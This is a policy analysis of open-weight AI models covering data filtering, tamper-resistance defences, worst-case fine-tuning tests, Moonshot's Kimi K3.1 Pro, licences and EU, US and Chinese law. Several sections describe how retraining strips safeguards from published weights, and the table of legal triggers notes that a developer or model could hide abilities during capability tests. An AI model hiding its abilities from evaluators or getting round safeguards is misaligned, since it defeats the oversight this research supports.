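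Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps takes little computing power. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text may be harder to get than the computing power. Their fine-tuning set came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and the set contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

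A filtered model can also use information given in its prompt. When the team supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about the paper, filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore look up some of what it never learned, although a person who can find the right paper may not need the model.

The models in this study were small and deliberately basic, and a multiple-choice test covers only part of what a weapon-maker would need. It is uncertain whether the result holds for larger models, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers encouraging evidence. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as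 much compute as an unfiltered one to reach the same performance in the unwanted subject.

Slow relearning does not prove that filtering alone made a model resistant to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an unfiltered model could be made to relearn more slowly than a filtered one without changing its answers.

Developers already rely on filtering training data for models trained on genetic or protein sequences rather than text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Yet in October 2026 *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* described such models' resistance to retraining as untested, and set out to measure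 what it would take to restore the missing ability.

### Training a model to resist modification

Filtering has to begin before pretraining, so researchers have also looked for protections that developers can add to a finished model. One method, TAR, simulates attempts to retrain the model and trains it to resist them. Another, circuit breaking, alters the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal signals.

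These protections have done badly in later tests. A review by O'Brien and colleagues found that retraining consistently undid existing protections within several hundred steps, and often sooner. Two groups found that TAR resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Withstanding a few hundred steps gives little protection, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

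Circuit breaking was more useful when combined with filtering. It made the filtered models worse at answering biology questions from a supplied passage, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination of the defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Even the successful results show only that the attacks in the study failed. Once the weights are public, other people can keep trying better attacks indefinitely.

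*DETER* (2026) proposes a method that falls between filtering the training data and adding protections later. The developer keeps the general data but pauses pretraining at regular intervals to suppress what the model has learned from a set of dangerous documents. The method was proposed in November 2026, so independent researchers have had little time to test it.

### Testing a copy trained towards harm

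A developer can assume that someone will remove its model's safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, instead of trying to make the safeguards permanent. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology copy on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It trained the cybersecurity copy on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

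Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both fields, the company had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

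This is close to what Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023, that developers fine-tune a model and test the result before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI used its own training software, which it considers the best in the field, so most attackers at the time would probably have achieved less. OpenAI did not publish the harmful copies, but other researchers can run a similar experiment on the public weights.

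The test could cover only the training methods OpenAI knew in 2025. Qwen2.5-32B became a far stronger reasoner within five months of its release because other teams found a better way to train it, and the same could happen to a model that passed a worst-case test. The comparison with existing open models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve. OpenAI's other condition, that the retrained copy stay below High, does not depend on competitors' models.

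### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026. During training, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software faults. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a group of security tasks used for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

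Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark, xdev-bench-hard. An agent receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed fault. It has three attempts to make the program run code that the agent chooses, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

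| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the benchmark may have only 21 tasks. If so, the model failed two more tasks with the data removed. If the two versions of K3.1 Pro were equally able and their six failures were split between them at random, the published version would have four or more of them about a third of the time. The same percentage difference on a benchmark with more tasks would be more convincing.

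Even at face value, the reduction is modest. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3, and removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The published model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

One likely reason is that Moonshot filtered its data later in training than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered theirs from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot appears to have removed data only from the later stages, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

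Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Moonshot has not published the benchmark and has published only one of the two versions. The testing company Artificial Analysis examined the published version, and Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that it had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model. It also refused no questions on safety grounds, much as GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The test is an outside check on the model's capabilities, but it cannot show how much difference the filtering made.

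Moonshot does not appear to have reported whether further training restores the ability, which would be the most useful result to have. If a few days of training on security tasks raised the published model's score from 81.0% to 90.5%, the filtering would delay an attacker only briefly.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November, 12 days after the hosted release, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During those 12 days Moonshot could watch how customers used the model and could still have postponed publishing the weights. OpenAI had kept the same option for nine months by releasing GPT-2 in stages. Z.ai used it when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, after seeing the model's cyber skills improve (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

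Outside testers could prompt the hosted K3.1 Pro but could not retrain it. They could test how well its filtering withstood retraining only after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer stop the release. Few of them can afford the experiment even now, because the model is so large. Moonshot could give a few testers the weights of its next model before publication, while a bad result could still stop the release.

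### Why biology may be easier to filter than cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. Their filter could remove most of the relevant biology and leave the model's general abilities intact. Filtering has been less successful against general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text, which a model can learn from many sources.

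Cyber skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and does not fit neatly into either group. An attacker, much like a programmer repairing a fault, has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it uses memory and test a guess. Moonshot kept the general coding data, and the model's exploit score still rose far above K3's. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap between offensive and defensive skills as an open question for filtering. Filtering out more data would remove more of the unwanted ability but also damage the coding skills that customers pay for.

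Cyber agents also depend less on remembered facts. Moonshot's benchmark gives the agent the source code and a hint. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering training data does not stop a model from using information supplied this way.

Filtering will probably also last longer in biology than in cybersecurity, because the ability it removes seems harder to restore. A program can check within minutes whether an exploit works, which gives reinforcement learning a verifiable reward, and K3.1 Pro already succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. In biology, properly testing an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be expensive. However, nobody has run the same retraining experiment in both fields on a model of K3.1 Pro's size.

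Moonshot also has a reason to limit its filtering. It argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A model with no security knowledge would be of little use for this.

### What developers publish about safety

The largest closed developers generally publish more about safety than the followers do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. The grades cover company policies as well as documents. The low marks for Meta and xAI suggest that a large budget does not guarantee good reporting. The two companies that failed both publish the weights of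 their leading models, so they cannot recall a faulty version.

The documents for individual models differ too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published a model card and a research paper that together explain which dangerous abilities the company tried to bring out, which models it used for comparison and how an internal safety group reviewed the conclusion. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's main document at launch was an announcement of mostly benchmark results. Maier points out that it doesn't describe the training data or the amount of compute.

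Moonshot, however, compared versions of its model trained with and without the security data and published the result, though it was not especially flattering. Larger companies had not disclosed such a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported the same comparison for their own filters, outsiders could learn how the effect of filtering changes with the subject and the size of the model.

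Other Chinese developers have begun to discuss such measures. Colville writes that Z.ai and Concordia AI recommended filtering as a possible safeguard in a joint report in September 2026. In November a DeepSeek researcher said at a conference that the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities. Both statements suggest that Moonshot's approach may spread, though neither is evidence about a particular model.

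### What a licence can enforce

A licence is a contract, so it works best against a company the developer can identify and sue. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, with two main commercial conditions. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group has earned more than $20 million over 12 months. A commercial product must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. K3.1 Pro has similar conditions, according to Metro Libre.

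The K3 licence also requires users to obey the law, but it has no specific clause on cyberattacks. Purely internal use is exempt from the commercial conditions. Someone who secretly used K3 to break into a hospital's computers would breach the licence, but they would already be committing a crime, and Moonshot would probably never find out.

Other developers' licences set looser or stricter conditions. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2, Qwen and gpt-oss among those with permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as copies keep the legal notice. Llama and MiniMax M3 come with rules on acceptable use. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion. Lambert also observes that requirements to display a model's name have mostly not lasted, even though outsiders can easily check compliance.

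The separate agreement for large hosts could do more for oversight than any rule addressed to attackers. Moonshot could refuse to sign unless a host screens requests or keeps records long enough to recognise an attack campaign. The public licence contains no such requirement, and one in the separate agreement would not apply to hosts below the revenue threshold or to anyone running the model on their own servers.

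### A limit that rises with the frontier

The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as aiming not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months.

The rule would prevent a new cyber ability from first appearing in a model that nobody can withdraw. It would also give defenders a chance to prepare using a closed model before an open one is released. Few developers of open-weight models have committed to anything this specific.

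But three months is a lenient standard. In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the rule would not have delayed the models AISI tested. The rule also allows a model to come very close to the frontier. According to Colville, K3.1 Pro is only 3 percentage points behind Claude Mythos 5 on one important cyber benchmark.

The rule also permits more as closed models improve. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months preparing the network, and the first attempt to take it over succeeded,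 according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Real networks would be harder to attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so from early December the three-month standard would allow Moonshot to publish a model with cyber abilities just short of Astra's. That model would be more dangerous than Astra, because OpenAI can still refuse requests to Astra. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

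Moonshot could instead compare its releases with other open-weight models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. K3.1 Pro would pass that test on Moonshot's own benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher, but fail it on Artificial Analysis's, where K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models. Moonshot could be stricter still by setting a fixed limit, such as not publishing any model that can take over a network like Zero Energy until common defences can stop it, even if many closed models have already done so.

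Any version of the rule needs someone other than Moonshot to apply it. UK AISI and CAISI are the most obvious candidates because they have tested both Kimi K3 and leading closed models. But they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing, and Moonshot may not want to give unreleased weights to foreign governments. The Chinese authorities have more leverage. A week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find software faults, though the draft was still open for comment.

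A verifier would also need Moonshot to define its terms. A model can be behind the frontier on average but ahead at one kind of attack. A closed developer may offer a model to the public but reserve its full cyber abilities for approved customers, and it is unclear whether those abilities then count as public. At present, Moonshot chooses the closed model, the test and the margin by which its own model must fall short.

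## 2025 to 2026: which developers the new laws reach

Moonshot set its own limit on cyber abilities and can drop it at any time. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, place binding duties on some developers. They mostly require these developers to document their models, assess serious risks and report incidents, and none of the laws bans publishing weights. The EU determines which developers are covered mainly by training compute, while the three states use both compute and revenue. Most followers fall below at least one of these thresholds.

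### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. They apply to providers, meaning organisations that develop a model, or have one developed for them, and offer it in the EU under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Free downloads and hosted services both count as offers on the EU market.

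The provider has to keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

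Developers of open models do not have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without payment. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users under a second licence, or if it collects personal data in return for access, unless the data is only for security.

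The exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, where the Act presumes systemic risk. Above that level, providers of open models have the same duties as providers of closed ones, including adversarial testing.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) also explain when somebody who changes an existing model becomes a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the change took more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider then has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines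 for GPAI Models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

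Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

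The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a kind of marginal-risk test, but stricter than the comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss. A developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that another open-weight model already gives it, so successive releases do not gradually weaken the standard.

New York's law originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also covered models distilled from a larger one if the computing cost more than $5 million. California's law does not mention distilled models, as JD Supra notes. In 2026 New York replaced these rules with California's definitions. It also cut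 the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The distillation clause would probably have reached few followers anyway, because distillation can cost very little. DeepSeek used roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a few thousand dollars' worth of GPU time, to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's reasoning.

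Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the details, though this is the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed. In that version, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the transparency requirements, which include following its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe.

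| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers file a statement of who they are | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file the names of its main owners and three contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This filing serves the first function of oversight, knowing who trains a model. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file. They must report incidents, but the Act's main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

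### Four developers under these tests

The compute figures below are estimates, mostly of pretraining. They show how much higher the states set their threshold than the EU did.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Relative to the EU's systemic-risk threshold | Relative to the states' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.11 times | 0.011 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.58 times | 0.058 times |
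| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 times | 0.38 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (speculative) | 6.6 times | 0.66 times |

If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, even that model was below the states' threshold.

#### A non-profit with a fully open model

Olmo 3 took about 11 times the compute that normally makes a model general-purpose under EU law. Ai2 is therefore a provider of a general-purpose model, but it is exempt from the documentation duties as long as its licence meets the Commission's conditions. It still needs a training data summary and a copyright policy. The summary is easy because Ai2 has already published the data. The policy may be harder, because Ai2 has to identify and respect rights holders' reservations of their works. Anyone can search Ai2's data for a work that should not be there, which outsiders can't do when a closed developer reveals only a summary.

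The three state laws do not reach Ai2, which would need about 90 times as much compute to train what they define as a frontier model. New York separately exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, but there is no general exemption for non-profits.

When a public consortium, such as the Swiss one, develops a model, the provider is responsible. Freshfields explains that the provider is typically the coordinator, though in some cases it is the consortium itself.

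#### A Chinese company with revenue above $500 million

Alibaba easily meets the states' revenue test. Moonshot may meet it for 2026, since its annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in August, but the test counts revenue over the whole calendar year. The laws reach a company that meets the revenue test only if it has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6% of that.

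Kimi K3 is larger. Suppose Moonshot pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V3. The number of parameters that would have to be active for each token to reach each threshold is then:

EU: 10^25 / (6 × 14.8 trillion) = 113 billion

States: 10^26 / (6 × 14.8 trillion) = 1.13 trillion

These are 4% and 40% of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token and Amazon's Ergo uses 5%, so K3 could fall on either side of the EU threshold. It is probably well below the states' threshold unless Moonshot used far more text or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

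Moonshot would have duties in the EU even if it trained its models with less than 10^25 FLOP, because people there can download them. It probably cannot use the open-source exemption for K3, since the licence requires large hosts to sign a separate commercial agreement. Without the exemption, it would need technical documentation and a representative in the EU.

These laws are difficult to enforce against some developers. The Commission has leverage over a company that sells hosted access to European customers, but much less over one that only uploads weights to a public repository. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, but its attorney general might struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing. Even if the state could collect, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue.

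#### A firm that post-trains somebody else's weights

Cursor built Composer 2 by continuing the training of Kimi K2.5. Under the EU guideline, Cursor would become a provider if it used more than about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of K2.5's training compute. At the speed DeepSeek's GPUs reached on V3, that would take 1.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $3.2 million at $2 an hour. Most post-training takes far less compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% of V3's compute, so another company doing the same work on V3's published weights would not have become a provider under this guideline.

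Freshfields describes a fallback for a firm that neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP. This is 58 times lower than the limit based on Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5, and 27,000 GPU-hours would be enough to reach it. A company in Cursor's position would therefore benefit from a good estimate. When base developers keep their compute secret, the companies that build on their models are more likely to face the lower limit.

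The state laws handle modified models differently. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^24 on post-training. California counts both amounts, so the modified model is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used", and this company has used only 1% of the required amount. On that reading, it has no duties, though a court might read the clause differently. In New York, companies that only host models or build applications on them are not frontier developers either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

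SpaceX's recent acquisition of Cursor does not affect whether Cursor counts as a frontier developer. The state laws count affiliates' revenue only to decide whether a frontier developer is a large one.

#### A large American company that publishes weights

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold, so Meta cannot use the open-source exemption for it. Meta can comply by following the EU's Code of Practice or by showing that other measures are adequate. It refused to sign the code in 2025, as PPC Land reported, which leaves it with the second option. Because the model was already on the market in August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

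Amazon's Ergo is newer, but Amazon could argue that it falls outside the systemic-risk tier. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the EU threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens. Even if it did, Amazon could tell the Commission that Ergo does not match the most advanced models, which is one of the grounds for contesting the classification. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, and the Commission would have to decide whether that gap is large enough.

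Ergo would need to be trained on about 300 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Trinity Large, to cross the states' threshold through pretraining alone. If Ergo is not a frontier model, Amazon's high revenue does not matter for it.

If a future open-weight model crosses 10^26 operations, California's duties will apply when the developer publishes it, because the law counts making a model available for modification or copying as deployment. Incident reports would be less reliable for such a model, because a developer has to report only what it discovers and may never learn what somebody did with downloaded weights. Some of the law's wording also fits closed models better. For example, one kind of critical incident is an unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but a developer that publishes weights usually authorises people to modify them.

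### Safety and trade in Washington

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House gave the main AI companies a testing framework that it did not plan to publish, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, was relaying what unnamed sources had told American media.

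The sources said that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities in benchmark tests, and that submission is voluntary. In practice, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part. The framework leaves out American open-weight models at first, though the government might review one later if its abilities improved sharply.

This is backwards as a safety rule. A company can withdraw or restrict a closed model after a bad test result, but it cannot recall published weights, so an open-weight developer has to learn of the problem before release. The exclusion did little harm while the best American open-weight models were months behind the closed ones, because tests of the closed models would already have shown what abilities to expect. It would matter much more if an American company published the weights of a model near the frontier.

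Other federal proposals have more to do with trade. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November, describes a plan to require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The aim was to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without imposing restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

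Under this plan, a model's country of origin would decide whether a company had to disclose it. Airbnb would have to disclose a harmless Qwen model but not a badly protected American one. A better rule for safety would cover base models from every country and require companies to name the exact version. Customers and investigators could then find the affected products if a base model turned out to have a fault. Such a rule would also have revealed the origin of Composer 2 at launch.

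Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. This too is mainly about trade, because paying for the data would not make a distilled model safer. Two Republican House committee chairmen have also opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. By mid-November the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over these matters, according to NDTV.

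Some safety concerns are specific to Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic such as Tibet. The think tank also acknowledges that no public evidence shows the Chinese government has planted a hidden fault in a model. Findings like CrowdStrike's are a reason to test particular models for particular uses, including American ones.

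### China's own rules

China's government has far more power over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba than any foreign regulator. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. These measures apply to Moonshot's chatbot, but regulators did not design them for model weights that somebody downloads in Brazil.

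The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 could apply to such a file. The draft covers AI tools that generate malware or find software faults. If the final rule treated a public download as an export and counted a general coding model as one of these tools, a company like Moonshot might need official permission to publish an open-weight model as good at exploiting software as K3.1 Pro.

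This could limit the spread of cyber abilities more effectively than any California or EU law. But export controls also keep useful tools from rivals, and a Chinese one could deprive foreign defenders of a model that Chinese agencies and companies still used.

### The argument over limits on publication

In July 2026, amid speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models, a group of American technology companies published an open letter urging the United States to build its own "strong, open ecosystem". They warned that early restrictions could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Supporters also say that open models cost less and let users keep their data on their own servers. The signatories had commercial reasons to object too, since Nvidia sells the chips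 that run these models and Meta publishes weights.

People who want limits on open-weight models, as Seger and colleagues did in 2023, argue first that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are published. As Hedlin summarises their concern, nobody has a "kill switch" for the copies. He reports that some safety experts now expect governments to ban open-weight models "before too long", but he thinks a ban would be a big mistake. He argues that people in other countries would use Chinese models instead, which may have weaker safeguards, and that the United States would have less credibility in negotiating safety standards with China if it had no comparable models subject to those standards.

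How much an American limit would achieve depends on which country's open-weight models are ahead. If the government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on general ability. A limit would achieve much more if it applied to an American model that was ahead of every Chinese one.

The Manhattan Institute wants the leading American laboratories to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would receive the antitrust safe harbour they have requested from Congress, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being accused of acting as a cartel.

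The institute's evidence about demand is strong. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. Among models above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases had one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases. Companies whose plans depend on a supply of models have good reason to prefer Chinese developers.

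Safety is the harder part of the plan. The institute says that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. In early December, K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed models, so an American competitor would have to be even closer to the frontier, and its release would give defenders less time to prepare. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time, so a failed evaluation would have to delay the release without the company losing its legal protection.

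Hedlin would instead have the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He also suggests that closed laboratories sell the right to distil their models. Neither plan would bind Moonshot, or an American company that did not want the money or the antitrust protection.

### Four ways to decide whom a law covers

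Lawmakers could use training compute, revenue, tested capability or the scale of hosting to decide which followers a law should cover.

| Trigger | Followers it would cover | Cost to small developers | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Those with the largest runs, such as Meta under the EU threshold | Almost none if the threshold is high | Use more efficient methods, or build on another company's weights |
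| Revenue | Rich companies such as Alibaba and Amazon | None | Publish before earning much |
| Tested capability | Anyone whose finished model is dangerous enough, including firms that only post-train | A test, even for harmless models | Hide abilities during the test, or add them afterwards |
| Hosting at scale | Companies that run popular models for customers | None for those that only publish weights | Use a private server or a host in another country |

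The state laws impose their strictest duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue. The revenue test protects companies that could not afford to comply, but it does not measure danger. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run at 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, which a start-up with wealthy investors could pay before it had any customers. That start-up would count as a frontier developer but would have no duty to assess catastrophic risk.

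A compute test is useful because developers can apply it before training starts. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour compute and revenue over tested capability. The department must also keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", so it is unlikely to recommend covering developers behind the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation.

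Tested capability is a better measure of danger, and two governments already use versions of it. The White House framework reportedly selects models by their results on cyber benchmarks. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel. But the Commission compares the model's capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models. If a developer is always four months behind the leaders, its models might never qualify on capabilities, even though each could be more dangerous than models the Commission covered a year earlier. A fixed standard, such as the ability to take over a particular simulated network, would avoid this problem.

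Such a test can be cheap to run but take months to build. Ten attempts by GLM-5.2 at AISI's simulated network would cost about $460, but AISI spent five months preparing the harder Zero Energy network. If a public institute built the tests and let small developers use them, a first check would cost those developers little. Only developers with worrying results would need the more expensive kind of test, in which somebody retrains the model to bring out its worst abilities. A developer could still hide an ability before release, but if the weights are open, other people can repeat the test afterwards.

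A hosting trigger would apply to the companies that run a model, whoever trained it. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights does not immediately give everyone the same abilities, because running a large model at scale takes specialised computing that most people cannot afford. Governments could therefore require the largest hosts to screen requests and keep records long enough to recognise a campaign like GTG-1002's. Such a rule would cover American companies that host Kimi or GLM, models that laws aimed at developers struggle to reach.

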